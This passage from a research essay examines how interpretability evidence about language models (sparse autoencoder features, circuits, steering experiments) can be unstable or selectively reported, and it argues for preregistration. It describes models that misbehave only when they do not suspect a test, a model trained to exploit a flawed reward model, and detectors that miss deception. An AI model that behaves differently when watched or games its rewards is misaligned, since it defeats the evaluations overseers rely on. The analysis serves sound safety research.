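Rewording a description made little difference to most scores, but drawing a new random sample of texts from the same source made a large one. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The effect of changing the source is harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But the rankings also disagreed between two collections of general web text, where such a difference in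 subject matter doesn't explain the disagreement.

The average scores did not reflect any of this. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a similar result from scoring one public SAE five times with different seeds. The average description score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Errors on individual features cancel out in an average, so a developer can make a fairly repeatable claim about a whole dictionary but have little basis for calling any one feature unusually clear, and safety reports rely on individual features.

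A low ICC could also occur because most features in a dictionary are about equally easy to describe, so that even modest noise changes their order. That would be less alarming than large swings in each score, but a list of the ten clearest features would still mean very little.

Scores for whole SAEs have problems too. Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing them. From the five repeat runs, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

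$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation across the five runs, and $t_{0.025,4}$ is the multiplier for 95% confidence with that number of runs. The best test used probes on 113 datasets and could detect a difference of less than 0.01 on an average score of about 0.8. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, disables features linked to one concept and checks whether the damage stays confined to that concept. At one common setting, its average score was 0.094 and the smallest difference it could detect was 0.083, almost as large as the score. At another setting, its scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends dropping this test, along with a related one that had similar faults.

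He then trained four slightly different SAE designs, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the designs with confidence, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction. At nine of the other settings, a different design scored best with each seed. An analyst who ran one of these tests with a single seed would still find a best design and could report it with no sign that the result depended on the seed.

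### Which choices matter most

These studies use different units, so the ranking below is rough. It gives more weight to choices that change which features exist or which look best than to choices that shift a rate by a few points.

| Choice | Largest measured effect | Model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | 70% of features not shared with a second run | Llama 3 8B |
| Texts sampled for scoring | Reliability of feature scores near zero | Pythia-160m and Apertus-8B |
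| Dictionary size | 43% of features missing from a dictionary half the size | GPT-2 small |
| Metric for circuits | Fixing it cuts the flip rate by 14 points | GPT-2 small |
| Sparsity | Unstable features rise from 5% to 12% | GPT-2 small |
| Type of ablation | Fixing it cuts the flip rate by 3 points | GPT-2 small |
| Size threshold for circuits | Fixing it cuts the flip rate by 2.5 points | GPT-2 small |

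Sparsity may deserve a higher rank, because the table includes its effect on stability but not the mixing of concepts. Layer and steering strength are hard to rank because they can make a finding disappear or reverse, which matters more than a percentage change in some cases and not at all in others. The seed ranks first for SAEs, where it sets the starting weights of the whole dictionary, but it had almost no effect on Mahale's circuits, where it selected the prompts.

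None of these studies varied the settings of an SAE or a circuit analysis on a frontier model. The largest models in the SAE experiments have about 9 billion parameters. Cammarata's team studied much larger models, but examined their neurons rather than learned dictionaries. On steering strength, Anthropic remarked that moderate and strong amplification could have opposite effects in Mythos Preview.

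SAEs trained with different seeds could share more or fewer features in larger models. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and developers' dictionaries can be very large. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. But the features for concepts that developers monitor may be among the stable ones. Anthropic could test this by training a second SAE on the same snapshot with a new seed and counting how many of the monitored features reappear.

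## How prompt sets and displayed features shape the picture

Even if a "deception" feature reappeared in every training run, its label would still be based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Those texts can suggest a much cleaner concept than the feature's weaker activations support.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two features in a model that sorts texts into categories such as World and Business. One feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations seemed to concern international conflict in general. The other activated most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle, but some of its weaker activations had nothing to do with spacecraft. The paper calls this pattern common.

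### Precision and sensitivity

A feature's precision is the share of the texts activating it that contain the concept. Its sensitivity is the share of the texts containing the concept that activate it:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$$

In an invented example, an analyst runs 100,000 texts through a model, and 500 of them involve deception. The "deception" feature is active on 1,000 texts, including 250 of the 500 that involve deception.

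| Counts as active if above | Active texts | Involving deception | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 4% |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 16% |
| 2 | 300 | 160 | 53% | 32% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 50% |

Three-quarters of the 1,000 texts that activate the feature don't involve deception, and the feature misses half of the 500 deceptive texts. A report that displayed only the top 20 texts would show neither problem, because all 20 involve deception. A random sample of 20 from the 1,000 would include only about five that do. Raising the threshold to 8 makes the label accurate, but the feature then activates on only 20 of the 500 deceptive texts.

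The analyst could reasonably reply that weak activations matter less, because a feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength. If the average strengths in the four bands are 10, 5, 3 and 1, deceptive texts make up 25% of the feature's active texts and 44% of its total strength, so most of that strength still comes from other texts.

Low precision does limited harm in a monitoring system like Anthropic's, where researchers read the flagged transcripts. Low sensitivity is worse if a developer argues that a model was honest because its deception feature stayed inactive. A feature's top examples can't reveal low sensitivity, because they include only texts that strongly activated the feature and none that it missed.

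### One neuron in three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem early and clearly in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences by how strongly each activated a given neuron in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

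The researchers also checked how easily people see patterns in such lists. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 top-ten sets and 14% of the 29 random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator saw a pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which nobody would expect to represent concepts. Both annotators found a pattern in the ten highest-scoring sentences for 82% of these directions, and the rate for neurons was no higher. The researchers attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, which is why the pattern changes with the collection. On average,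 a neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Some patterns did hold across collections of text. The researchers tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers advised testing an interpretation on several collections.

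### What later work found in SAE features

Researchers developed SAEs partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Later work has found problems with both the labels and the sensitivity of SAE features, so they may not be immune to this illusion either.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another label mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were picked to promote the paper's own labelling tool, so they don't show how common such errors are.

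In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. They tested features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for fit, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

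In a blinded check, annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of texts that did activate it.

Six per cent is low, but it covers only the features that were easiest to test. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random and dropped 79% of them because the features activated too rarely or failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Rare safety features could easily be among those dropped. The test also compares a feature only with its own examples, not with the whole concept. If all 15 examples of a "deception" feature are about perjury, the new texts will be about perjury too, and a perfect score won't show that the feature detects a chatbot hiding a failed test.

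Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is the sparsity penalty, which can keep a general feature, such as "maths", inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. A larger SAE might therefore contain the grader feature that Anthropic failed to find in April, while some of its other features fail to activate on more of the relevant inputs.

AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts, tests whether a feature matches its description. It takes 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE features and asks how well different methods separate texts that contain each concept from texts that don't. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports the published results for a version of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

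| Detector | Average score |
|---|---|
| The SAE feature already paired with the concept | 0.755 |
| The best of about 16,000 SAE features, chosen with labelled texts | 0.911 |
| A classifier that uses only which words appear | 0.931 |

So the feature whose description matched the concept was often not the best at detecting it. The higher SAE score is fair because the benchmark chose each feature on one set of texts and scored it on another. Rumbelow is promoting a rival to SAEs that scored 0.937, but the three scores in the table come from the benchmark's own leaderboard.

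Even a seemingly neutral rule, such as displaying the features that matter most to the reconstruction, can select the least reproducible ones, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In some models, a few huge activations concentrate up to 99.9% of the variation along one direction. An SAE can build that direction from many combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 matched.

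### Different prompts, different circuits

The choice of prompts can change a circuit, just as the choice of text collection changed the apparent meaning of neuron 221. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with no meaning to interpret. Each prompt contains a string of unrelated words and later repeats the start of the string, and the model has to copy the word that came next the first time. Given "A B C D … A B C", it should output "D".

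The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the training data, and added a control set that mixed all four. They extracted three circuits per set from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 in total. They kept the task and method the same.

The circuits differed between bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections than those for common words. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, only about 15% of the connections found appeared in every set. An analyst who saw only the diagrams might well conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

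Makou and colleagues argue that it uses one mechanism. Their main test starts with the connections common to all five sets, then adds the ones found only for band $b$ and measures the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency compares the gain on the other four sets with the gain on the band's own prompts:

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b' \neq b}\Delta_{b \to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

Here $\Delta_b$ is the gain on band $b$ and $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ is the gain on set $b'$. If the added connections specifically helped with rare words, they would help much less on other prompts and the ratio would be low. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own prompts and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio in any model was 81%.

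Other tests supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band. When the researchers repeated the main circuit tests on a grammar task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to match a subject, circuits with different connections again mostly worked on each other's prompts.

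A test that never finds separate mechanisms would give the same results, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small models to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue word and reciting a memorized answer after another. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and the method met all the detection criteria the researchers had set in advance.

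This makes a good case for a single copying mechanism, though some results complicate it. Connections found for a band still helped that band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set disabled connections to zero, but that change left the larger models barely able to do the task. With a third type of ablation, transfer efficiency in the largest model fell to 66%, although the gap between bands was not statistically significant. Copying also requires the same computation for common and rare words, so a shared mechanism is least surprising for this kind of task.

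Other tasks have given different results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, which the paper takes as its strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Arithmetic and one other task had no such pairs. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable either, but he varied the method and circuit size much more than Makou and colleagues did.

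If a developer found one circuit for lies about test results and another for lies about money, running each circuit on the other's prompts would be much more informative than comparing the two diagrams, which would not settle whether the model lies in one way or two. The test also needs a strict scoring rule. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the method rejected. That looser rule raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and 85 in the largest.

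### How often the method worked

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the displayed examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Without these disclosures, a reader who saw several clear examples would naturally assume that the method usually works.

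The one-quarter figure is rough, since the researchers say it is hard to quantify and "satisfying" is their own judgement. It also covers only the prompts they chose to try, which may be easier or harder than the conversations a safety reviewer cares about. Even so, it shows that failure was the usual outcome, which readers could not have learned from any number of good diagrams. The paper refers readers to a companion, *Circuit Tracing*, for a more systematic evaluation.

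A similar figure qualifies one of the paper's best-known findings, that the model plans its rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They say the tool may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but doesn't establish how often.

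A percentage may also count repeated samples from one prompt rather than different prompts. In one case study, researchers examined the model from the blind auditing game, which had learned to give responses that a flawed reward model would score highly. They asked it about law schools and sampled 50 continuations of a single reply. In 42% of them it told the user to call the emergency services, and in 56% it urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features linked to the reward model's biases cut these rates to 6% and 0%. The effect is large, but it was measured on only one prompt, so it gives no estimate of how many prompts would show a similar effect.

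The percentage of variation explained can mislead for a similar reason. Delisle and Tan describe a sparse autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the variation in a model's activations. Almost all of that variation lay along one dominant direction, and the autoencoder failed to explain 33% of the variation outside it.

Success rates matter most when a method finds nothing. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism. If the method detects such a mechanism with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

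$$P(\text{mechanism} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.1(1-s)}{0.1(1-s)+0.9}$$

The risk falls from 10% to about 1% with $s = 0.9$, but only to 7.7% with $s = 0.25$. The share of prompts that yield insight is not the same as a detection rate, but Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. They say that failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance they had missed it. Anthropic has also said publicly that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

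A random comparison gives readers another way to judge chosen examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who worked at Google, an AI developer, published one. They chose neurons at random and also tested random directions and random sentences. Without the random directions, finding a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets would have looked like a success for the method.

Examples reported without a success rate or a random comparison still show that such cases exist. That can be enough to justify an investigation, since one transcript in which a model hides a forbidden action is worth looking into however many others the analysts read. It is not enough to support a claim about what a model usually does, because three good examples might come from three attempts or from 3,000. If 1% of the features in a dictionary look clean but have misleading labels, an analyst choosing from 10,000 features has about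 100 of these to display. A reader who knows the dictionary size can at least make that calculation.

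## How a report can mislead without a false statement

The psychologists in Simmons and colleagues' review wanted to find effects. Small samples and noisy measurements usually made that harder, and the convention of accepting a false positive in only 5% of tests gave readers some protection. An AI developer often hopes to find no effect, such as no rise in misbehaviour when the model's awareness of being tested is suppressed. Fewer trials, a weaker detector or a higher threshold for what counts as misbehaviour make that result more likely. The 5% convention limits false positives, so it doesn't protect readers from a test that misses a real effect.

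### A clean run from a model that misbehaves

Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves in 5% of trials when it doesn't. Its developer knows neither fact. The developer suppresses the model's test awareness by steering and runs 50 trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that none of them shows misbehaviour is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%, so a single run would probably expose the problem.

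Steering involves choices, though. Suppose the developer tries four layers at three strengths, with 50 fresh trials for each of the 12 specifications, and the true rate is 5% in all of them. The chance of at least one clean run is

$$1-(1-0.077)^{12} \approx 0.62$$

If a model misbehaves in 5% of trials, a developer that tries 30 specifications in independent runs of 50 trials has a 91% chance of at least one run with no misbehaviour. It can then write, truthfully, that it observed no misbehaviour in 50 trials with test awareness suppressed. But 12 such runs produce, on average, 30 cases of misbehaviour in 600 trials. The developer might leave out the other runs because it sincerely believes that the clean run used the most sensible layer and that the other layers made the model's output strange.

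Those figures assume that the 12 specifications succeed or fail independently. If the developer saves one set of 50 transcripts and scores it with 12 versions of a detector, every version will probably detect blatant misbehaviour. If the versions always agreed, the chance of a clean result from trying all 12 would be 7.7%, the same as from trying one. If they formed three unrelated groups of four, with perfect agreement inside each group, the chance would be 21%. Real specifications fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement, and the studies of circuits and SAEs suggest that many are far from agreeing.

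Versions of a detector can also differ in sensitivity. If misbehaviour occurs in 5% of trials, a version with a threshold so high that it catches only a fifth of cases will flag 1% of trials on average, and has about a 60% chance of flagging none in 50. A developer who used only that version would be more likely than not to find nothing, without having to try any others.

### Positive claims and significance tests

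The same developer might also want to claim that safety training strengthened the model's honesty features. Suppose it tests 20 features at the 5% level, and training changed none of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Adjusting for the number of tests, as the salmon researchers did, solves this problem. With a significance threshold of 0.25% per test, the chance of any false finding falls back to about 5%.

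The same correction for multiple comparisons makes a real increase harder to detect, which helps a developer that hopes to find nothing. Suppose it compares 50 steered trials with 50 unsteered ones, and the unsteered trials contain no misbehaviour. Under a two-sided Fisher's exact test, it would take six cases among the steered trials to count as a significant increase. If the true rate in steered trials is 5%, the chance of seeing fewer than six is 96%. A developer who ran only this experiment and hid nothing could therefore almost always write "no statistically significant increase in misbehaviour". Correcting for 12 comparisons would make the analysis look more careful while raising the threshold to nine cases out of 50.

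### A flag rate that cannot change

With a percentile threshold, the developer can know the result before the model has done anything. Suppose the developer flags any transcript in which the deception feature's highest activation is above the 99th percentile, and recalculates that percentile for each new model from the model's own 10,000 transcripts. Ignoring ties, the cut-off $t$ satisfies

$$P(a > t) = 0.01$$

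where $a$ is a transcript's highest activation, so the system flags 100 transcripts every time. If the next model lies more and all its activations double, the cut-off doubles too, and the system still flags 100. The developer could report that the share of flagged transcripts held steady at 1%, but this would be equally true of an honest model and a deceptive one.

A cut-off carried over from an earlier model allows the flag rate to change, unlike one set to flag a fixed share of transcripts. If the old cut-off was 6 and 400 of the new model's 10,000 transcripts exceed it, the flag rate has risen to 4%. It is unclear from Anthropic's April card which kind of cut-off the company used. Flagging a fixed share is a reasonable way to limit the time researchers spend reading transcripts, but it would be a poor way to show that deception is rare.

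### Where selection can enter

The developer in the example could select results in at least six ways. In each case, a reader would have seen the selection if the report had included one fact that it left out.

| What the developer selects | What it can truthfully write | Omitted fact |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Steering at layer 20 produced no misbehaviour." | The results of the other 11 specifications |
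| Snapshot | "We tested a recent version of the model." | How it differs from the released version, and how other versions did |
| Prompts | "We used 50 realistic scenarios." | Which scenarios it dropped, and what happened in them |
| Examples | "In these three transcripts, the model considers cheating and decides against it." | How many transcripts the researchers read, and how they chose three |
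| Stopping point | "We saw no misbehaviour in 20 trials." | How many trials it had planned, and when it looked at the results |
| Wording | "We found no evidence of an increase." | The smallest increase the test was likely to detect |

The choice of prompts can affect the result more than chance does. The 5% rate might be an average of 10% in tasks where the model controls a computer and 0% in ordinary conversation. A sample of fifty ordinary conversations would then always show a rate of 0%.

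The more trials a developer runs, the less likely it is to see no failures. If each trial independently has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of seeing none in a planned 100 trials is 0.6%. If the developer checks after 20 and stops because nothing has gone wrong, the chance is 36%. It might have had a good reason to stop, such as the cost of the trials, but readers would still need to know that it had planned 100.

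Selecting a snapshot is often right, since versions of a model can really differ and a developer should release the one that behaves best. It becomes misleading when the developer publishes results from a version that customers don't get, or treats the selected version's score from the comparison as an unbiased estimate of how that version will behave.

### Power and positive controls

A null result is only worth something if the test would probably have found the problem. In the steering example, that depends on four numbers:

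$$P(\text{clean run}) = (1-r\,m\,s)^n$$

Here $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour when the model doesn't suspect a test, $m$ is the share of trials in which steering removes the suspicion, $s$ is the share of misbehaviour that the detector catches, and $n$ is the number of trials. The 7.7% figure holds only if steering and detection both work perfectly. If steering works in half the trials and the detector catches 80% of misbehaviour, the visible rate is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 2%, and the chance of a clean run rises to 36%.

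A developer can use positive controls to estimate $m$ and $s$. To estimate $s$, it can add transcripts known to contain misbehaviour to those the detector reads and count how many the detector catches. To estimate $m$, it can tell the model that it is being tested, apply the steering, and see whether the signs of awareness disappear. Anthropic's April experiment left $m$ uncertain because the only fall reported was in the awareness that the model expressed in its text.

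A more demanding control would test the whole experiment. The developer could train a copy of the model to misbehave in 5% of the trials in which it doesn't suspect a test, then put the copy through the same procedure. If the procedure misses the copy's misbehaviour, a clean result on the real model is very weak evidence that the real model behaves well. Makou and colleagues did something similar for circuits when they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms. But misbehaviour that researchers plant may be cruder than misbehaviour that arises by itself, so this control can make the procedure look better than it is.

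A power calculation gives the chance that a test will detect an effect of a stated size. If the true rate is 5%, the developer needs 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case with perfect steering and detection, or 149 with the weaker values above. If the true rate is 1%, the developer needs 299 and 748 trials, respectively. More trials are needed if the model sometimes misbehaves without steering. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires more than 400 trials in each condition.

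The developer can also use a clean run to calculate an upper limit on the misbehaviour rate. Finding nothing in 50 trials rules out, with 95% confidence, a visible rate above about 5.8%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 15% with the weaker steering and detector. The developer could therefore describe the same result as "no misbehaviour in 50 trials" or "a misbehaviour rate of up to 15% remains plausible". If the developer did several runs and reported the cleanest of 12, for example, even the 15% limit is too low.

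### Meta's 27 private variants

The best-documented selection of this kind by AI developers involves a popularity ranking. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could test several unreleased versions at once and publish only one score. They counted 27 versions from Meta between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's ranking for models that read images.

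If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat\beta_k\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\beta_k\right]$$

even when all the versions are identical, because the top score tends to go to the one with the luckiest votes. Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' or teams' models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

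How much a developer gains this way is in dispute. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, which cannot both be right for the same simulation. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

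The organisers also point out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They are right that this is ordinary noise, but picking the highest of several noisy scores is enough to inflate the result. The margins were roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average score a little over 20 points too high before any new votes. That is more than the organisers' figure, which may assume more votes, but much less than 50 or 100 points.

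The Decoder reports a better reply, which is that some versions are stronger than others, so the winner's score partly reflects real strength. The organisers also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. That answer disappointed the blogger Simon Willison, because a company can look at the scores before it decides which model to release. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) says he would like a footnote on each top model with the number of versions tested and the scores of those the company didn't release.

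If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This would warn readers about heavy selection and then correct for it, but it would not reveal the other versions' scores. Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently.

The researchers are not neutral, since many of them work for Cohere, a competing developer, and they began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing Cohere's model less often than its rivals'. LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer can submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that in 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

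A dispute about Llama 4 concerned which version of the model was tested and how Meta described it. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), credited a score of 1417 on LMArena to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That was true, but people could only download a different version, which did much worse when LMArena later tested it. In a statement Willison also reproduces, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the tested model to appeal to voters.

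Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which cites The Verge. Despite its headline, the article acknowledges that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". It criticises Meta for not telling readers that the results came from a different model than the freely available one.

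### X-hacking

Research on simpler models shows how easily a search can produce a convenient explanation. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied the practice of searching among models with similar accuracy for one whose explanation suits the analyst. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, such as a patient's age and height. Each choice in the search is defensible, but the analyst misleads by leaving out the models that gave a different explanation, which the researchers call "lying through omission".

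Researchers fitted a standard model to each of 23 datasets and noted which input mattered most. They then used software to search for a model that was at least as accurate but in which that input ranked below the top three. A search aimed directly at this goal succeeded on 15 of the datasets within an hour, including 14 within six minutes. In data on heart disease, greater height appeared to lower the risk in some of the more accurate models, but appeared to raise it or have no effect in others, including the standard model. An analyst could publish the explanation from any one of these models.

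The researchers also tried to make each dataset's four most important inputs look unimportant, but the search failed for 20 of these 92 inputs. An analyst can shift importance between inputs only when they carry some of the same information. For example, a model that predicts heating bills from two thermometers in the same room can rely on either one, so an analyst can pick the model that makes the preferred thermometer look important. If the inputs are independent, the analyst cannot change the explanation without changing the model's accuracy.

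Something similar could happen with SAEs, because many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well. But Sharma and colleagues studied tabular data rather than language models, so their success rates do not apply to SAEs.

### Fairwashing

In X-hacking, the analyst changes the model to get a better explanation. A developer defending a finished model usually can't do that, but it can still choose among explanations of the same model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) examines how a company could do this to make an unfair model look fair. The company would keep the model secret and publish a short list of if-then rules that mostly makes the same decisions.

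The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction:

$$\left|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $s$ marks the group. In one test, the secret model used census data to predict who had a high income, and the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. The researchers generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and chose the one that agreed with the model most often. It matched the model's prediction for 90.8% of people, but its gap was only 5.8 points. The remaining 9.2% of people were enough to hide more than half of the unfairness.

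The company could publish the rule list and its 91% agreement with the secret model without stating anything false. It would omit the secret model's own gap, which an auditor could find by counting the model's decisions. The method worked less well on records of criminal reoffending, where the chosen list reduced the gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model only 75% of the time.

The 2019 study found that agreement tended to be slightly lower for people the company had not targeted, which might have helped an auditor detect fairwashing. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets and found that it helped very little. Simple explanations with less than half the model's unfairness still agreed with the model more than 81% of the time on the hardest dataset and more than 96% on the easiest. Agreement was about as high for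 new people, and even for other models trained on the same task, so an auditor can't detect fairwashing from the agreement score alone.

### Has a developer done this with interpretability evidence?

No public evidence shows that a developer has selected its interpretability results in any of these ways. In the fairwashing studies, researchers deliberately produced misleading explanations to demonstrate that it could be done, and Sharma and colleagues state that they present no case of X-hacking "in the wild". The Llama 4 disputes involved real companies, but they were about votes on a model's answers.

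The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that there are none. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions because an outside organisation ran the tests and the versions appeared on a public website, where the researchers could collect the results of individual contests. But a developer runs its interpretability experiments on its own computers, and outsiders see only what it publishes, so they would have little chance of finding out if it had dropped 11 of 12 runs.

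That is no reason to assume it happens. Anthropic's April experiment is the closest real counterpart to the invented one, and Anthropic published its unfavourable result, a rise in misbehaviour.

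## What preregistration would let a reviewer detect

If a developer runs 12 versions of an experiment and publishes only the cleanest result, a reviewer has nothing to check it against. In a preregistered study, the developer files a timestamped plan of its hypotheses, methods and decision rules before seeing any results, and the reviewer later compares the report with the plan.

### The case for filing plans first

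*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for preregistering studies that use language models as participants, for example in economic games. These studies measure behaviour rather than internal activity, but the analyst faces many of the same choices as in interpretability research, including the model version, prompts, exclusions and metric.

Vaccaro demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring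 and present them as a robustness check. If the researcher had filed a plan naming six models, a reviewer would see that three were missing.

Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate economic behaviour, objected in 2023 that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit how many specifications anyone would try, so cheap experiments need registration more. Researchers who pool existing studies can also reanalyse their data at almost no cost, and registration is now widely endorsed in that field.

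Horton and colleagues' objection is stronger when readers can rerun the experiment, because a cherry-picked result is unlikely to go undetected if anyone can try ten other prompts for ten dollars. Outsiders cannot rerun an interpretability experiment on a closed model because they have no access to its activations.

Automation is making it easier for developers to try many specifications. An agent like the AI investigator that already reviews Anthropic's audit transcripts could choose a layer, train a probe and summarize the result, then repeat this 100 times overnight. With 100 independent specifications, the misbehaving model in the invented steering experiment would almost certainly produce at least one clean run.

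### What registration did in medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest record of preregistration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large heart trials funded by one US agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which investigators could have presented as the main one before registration.

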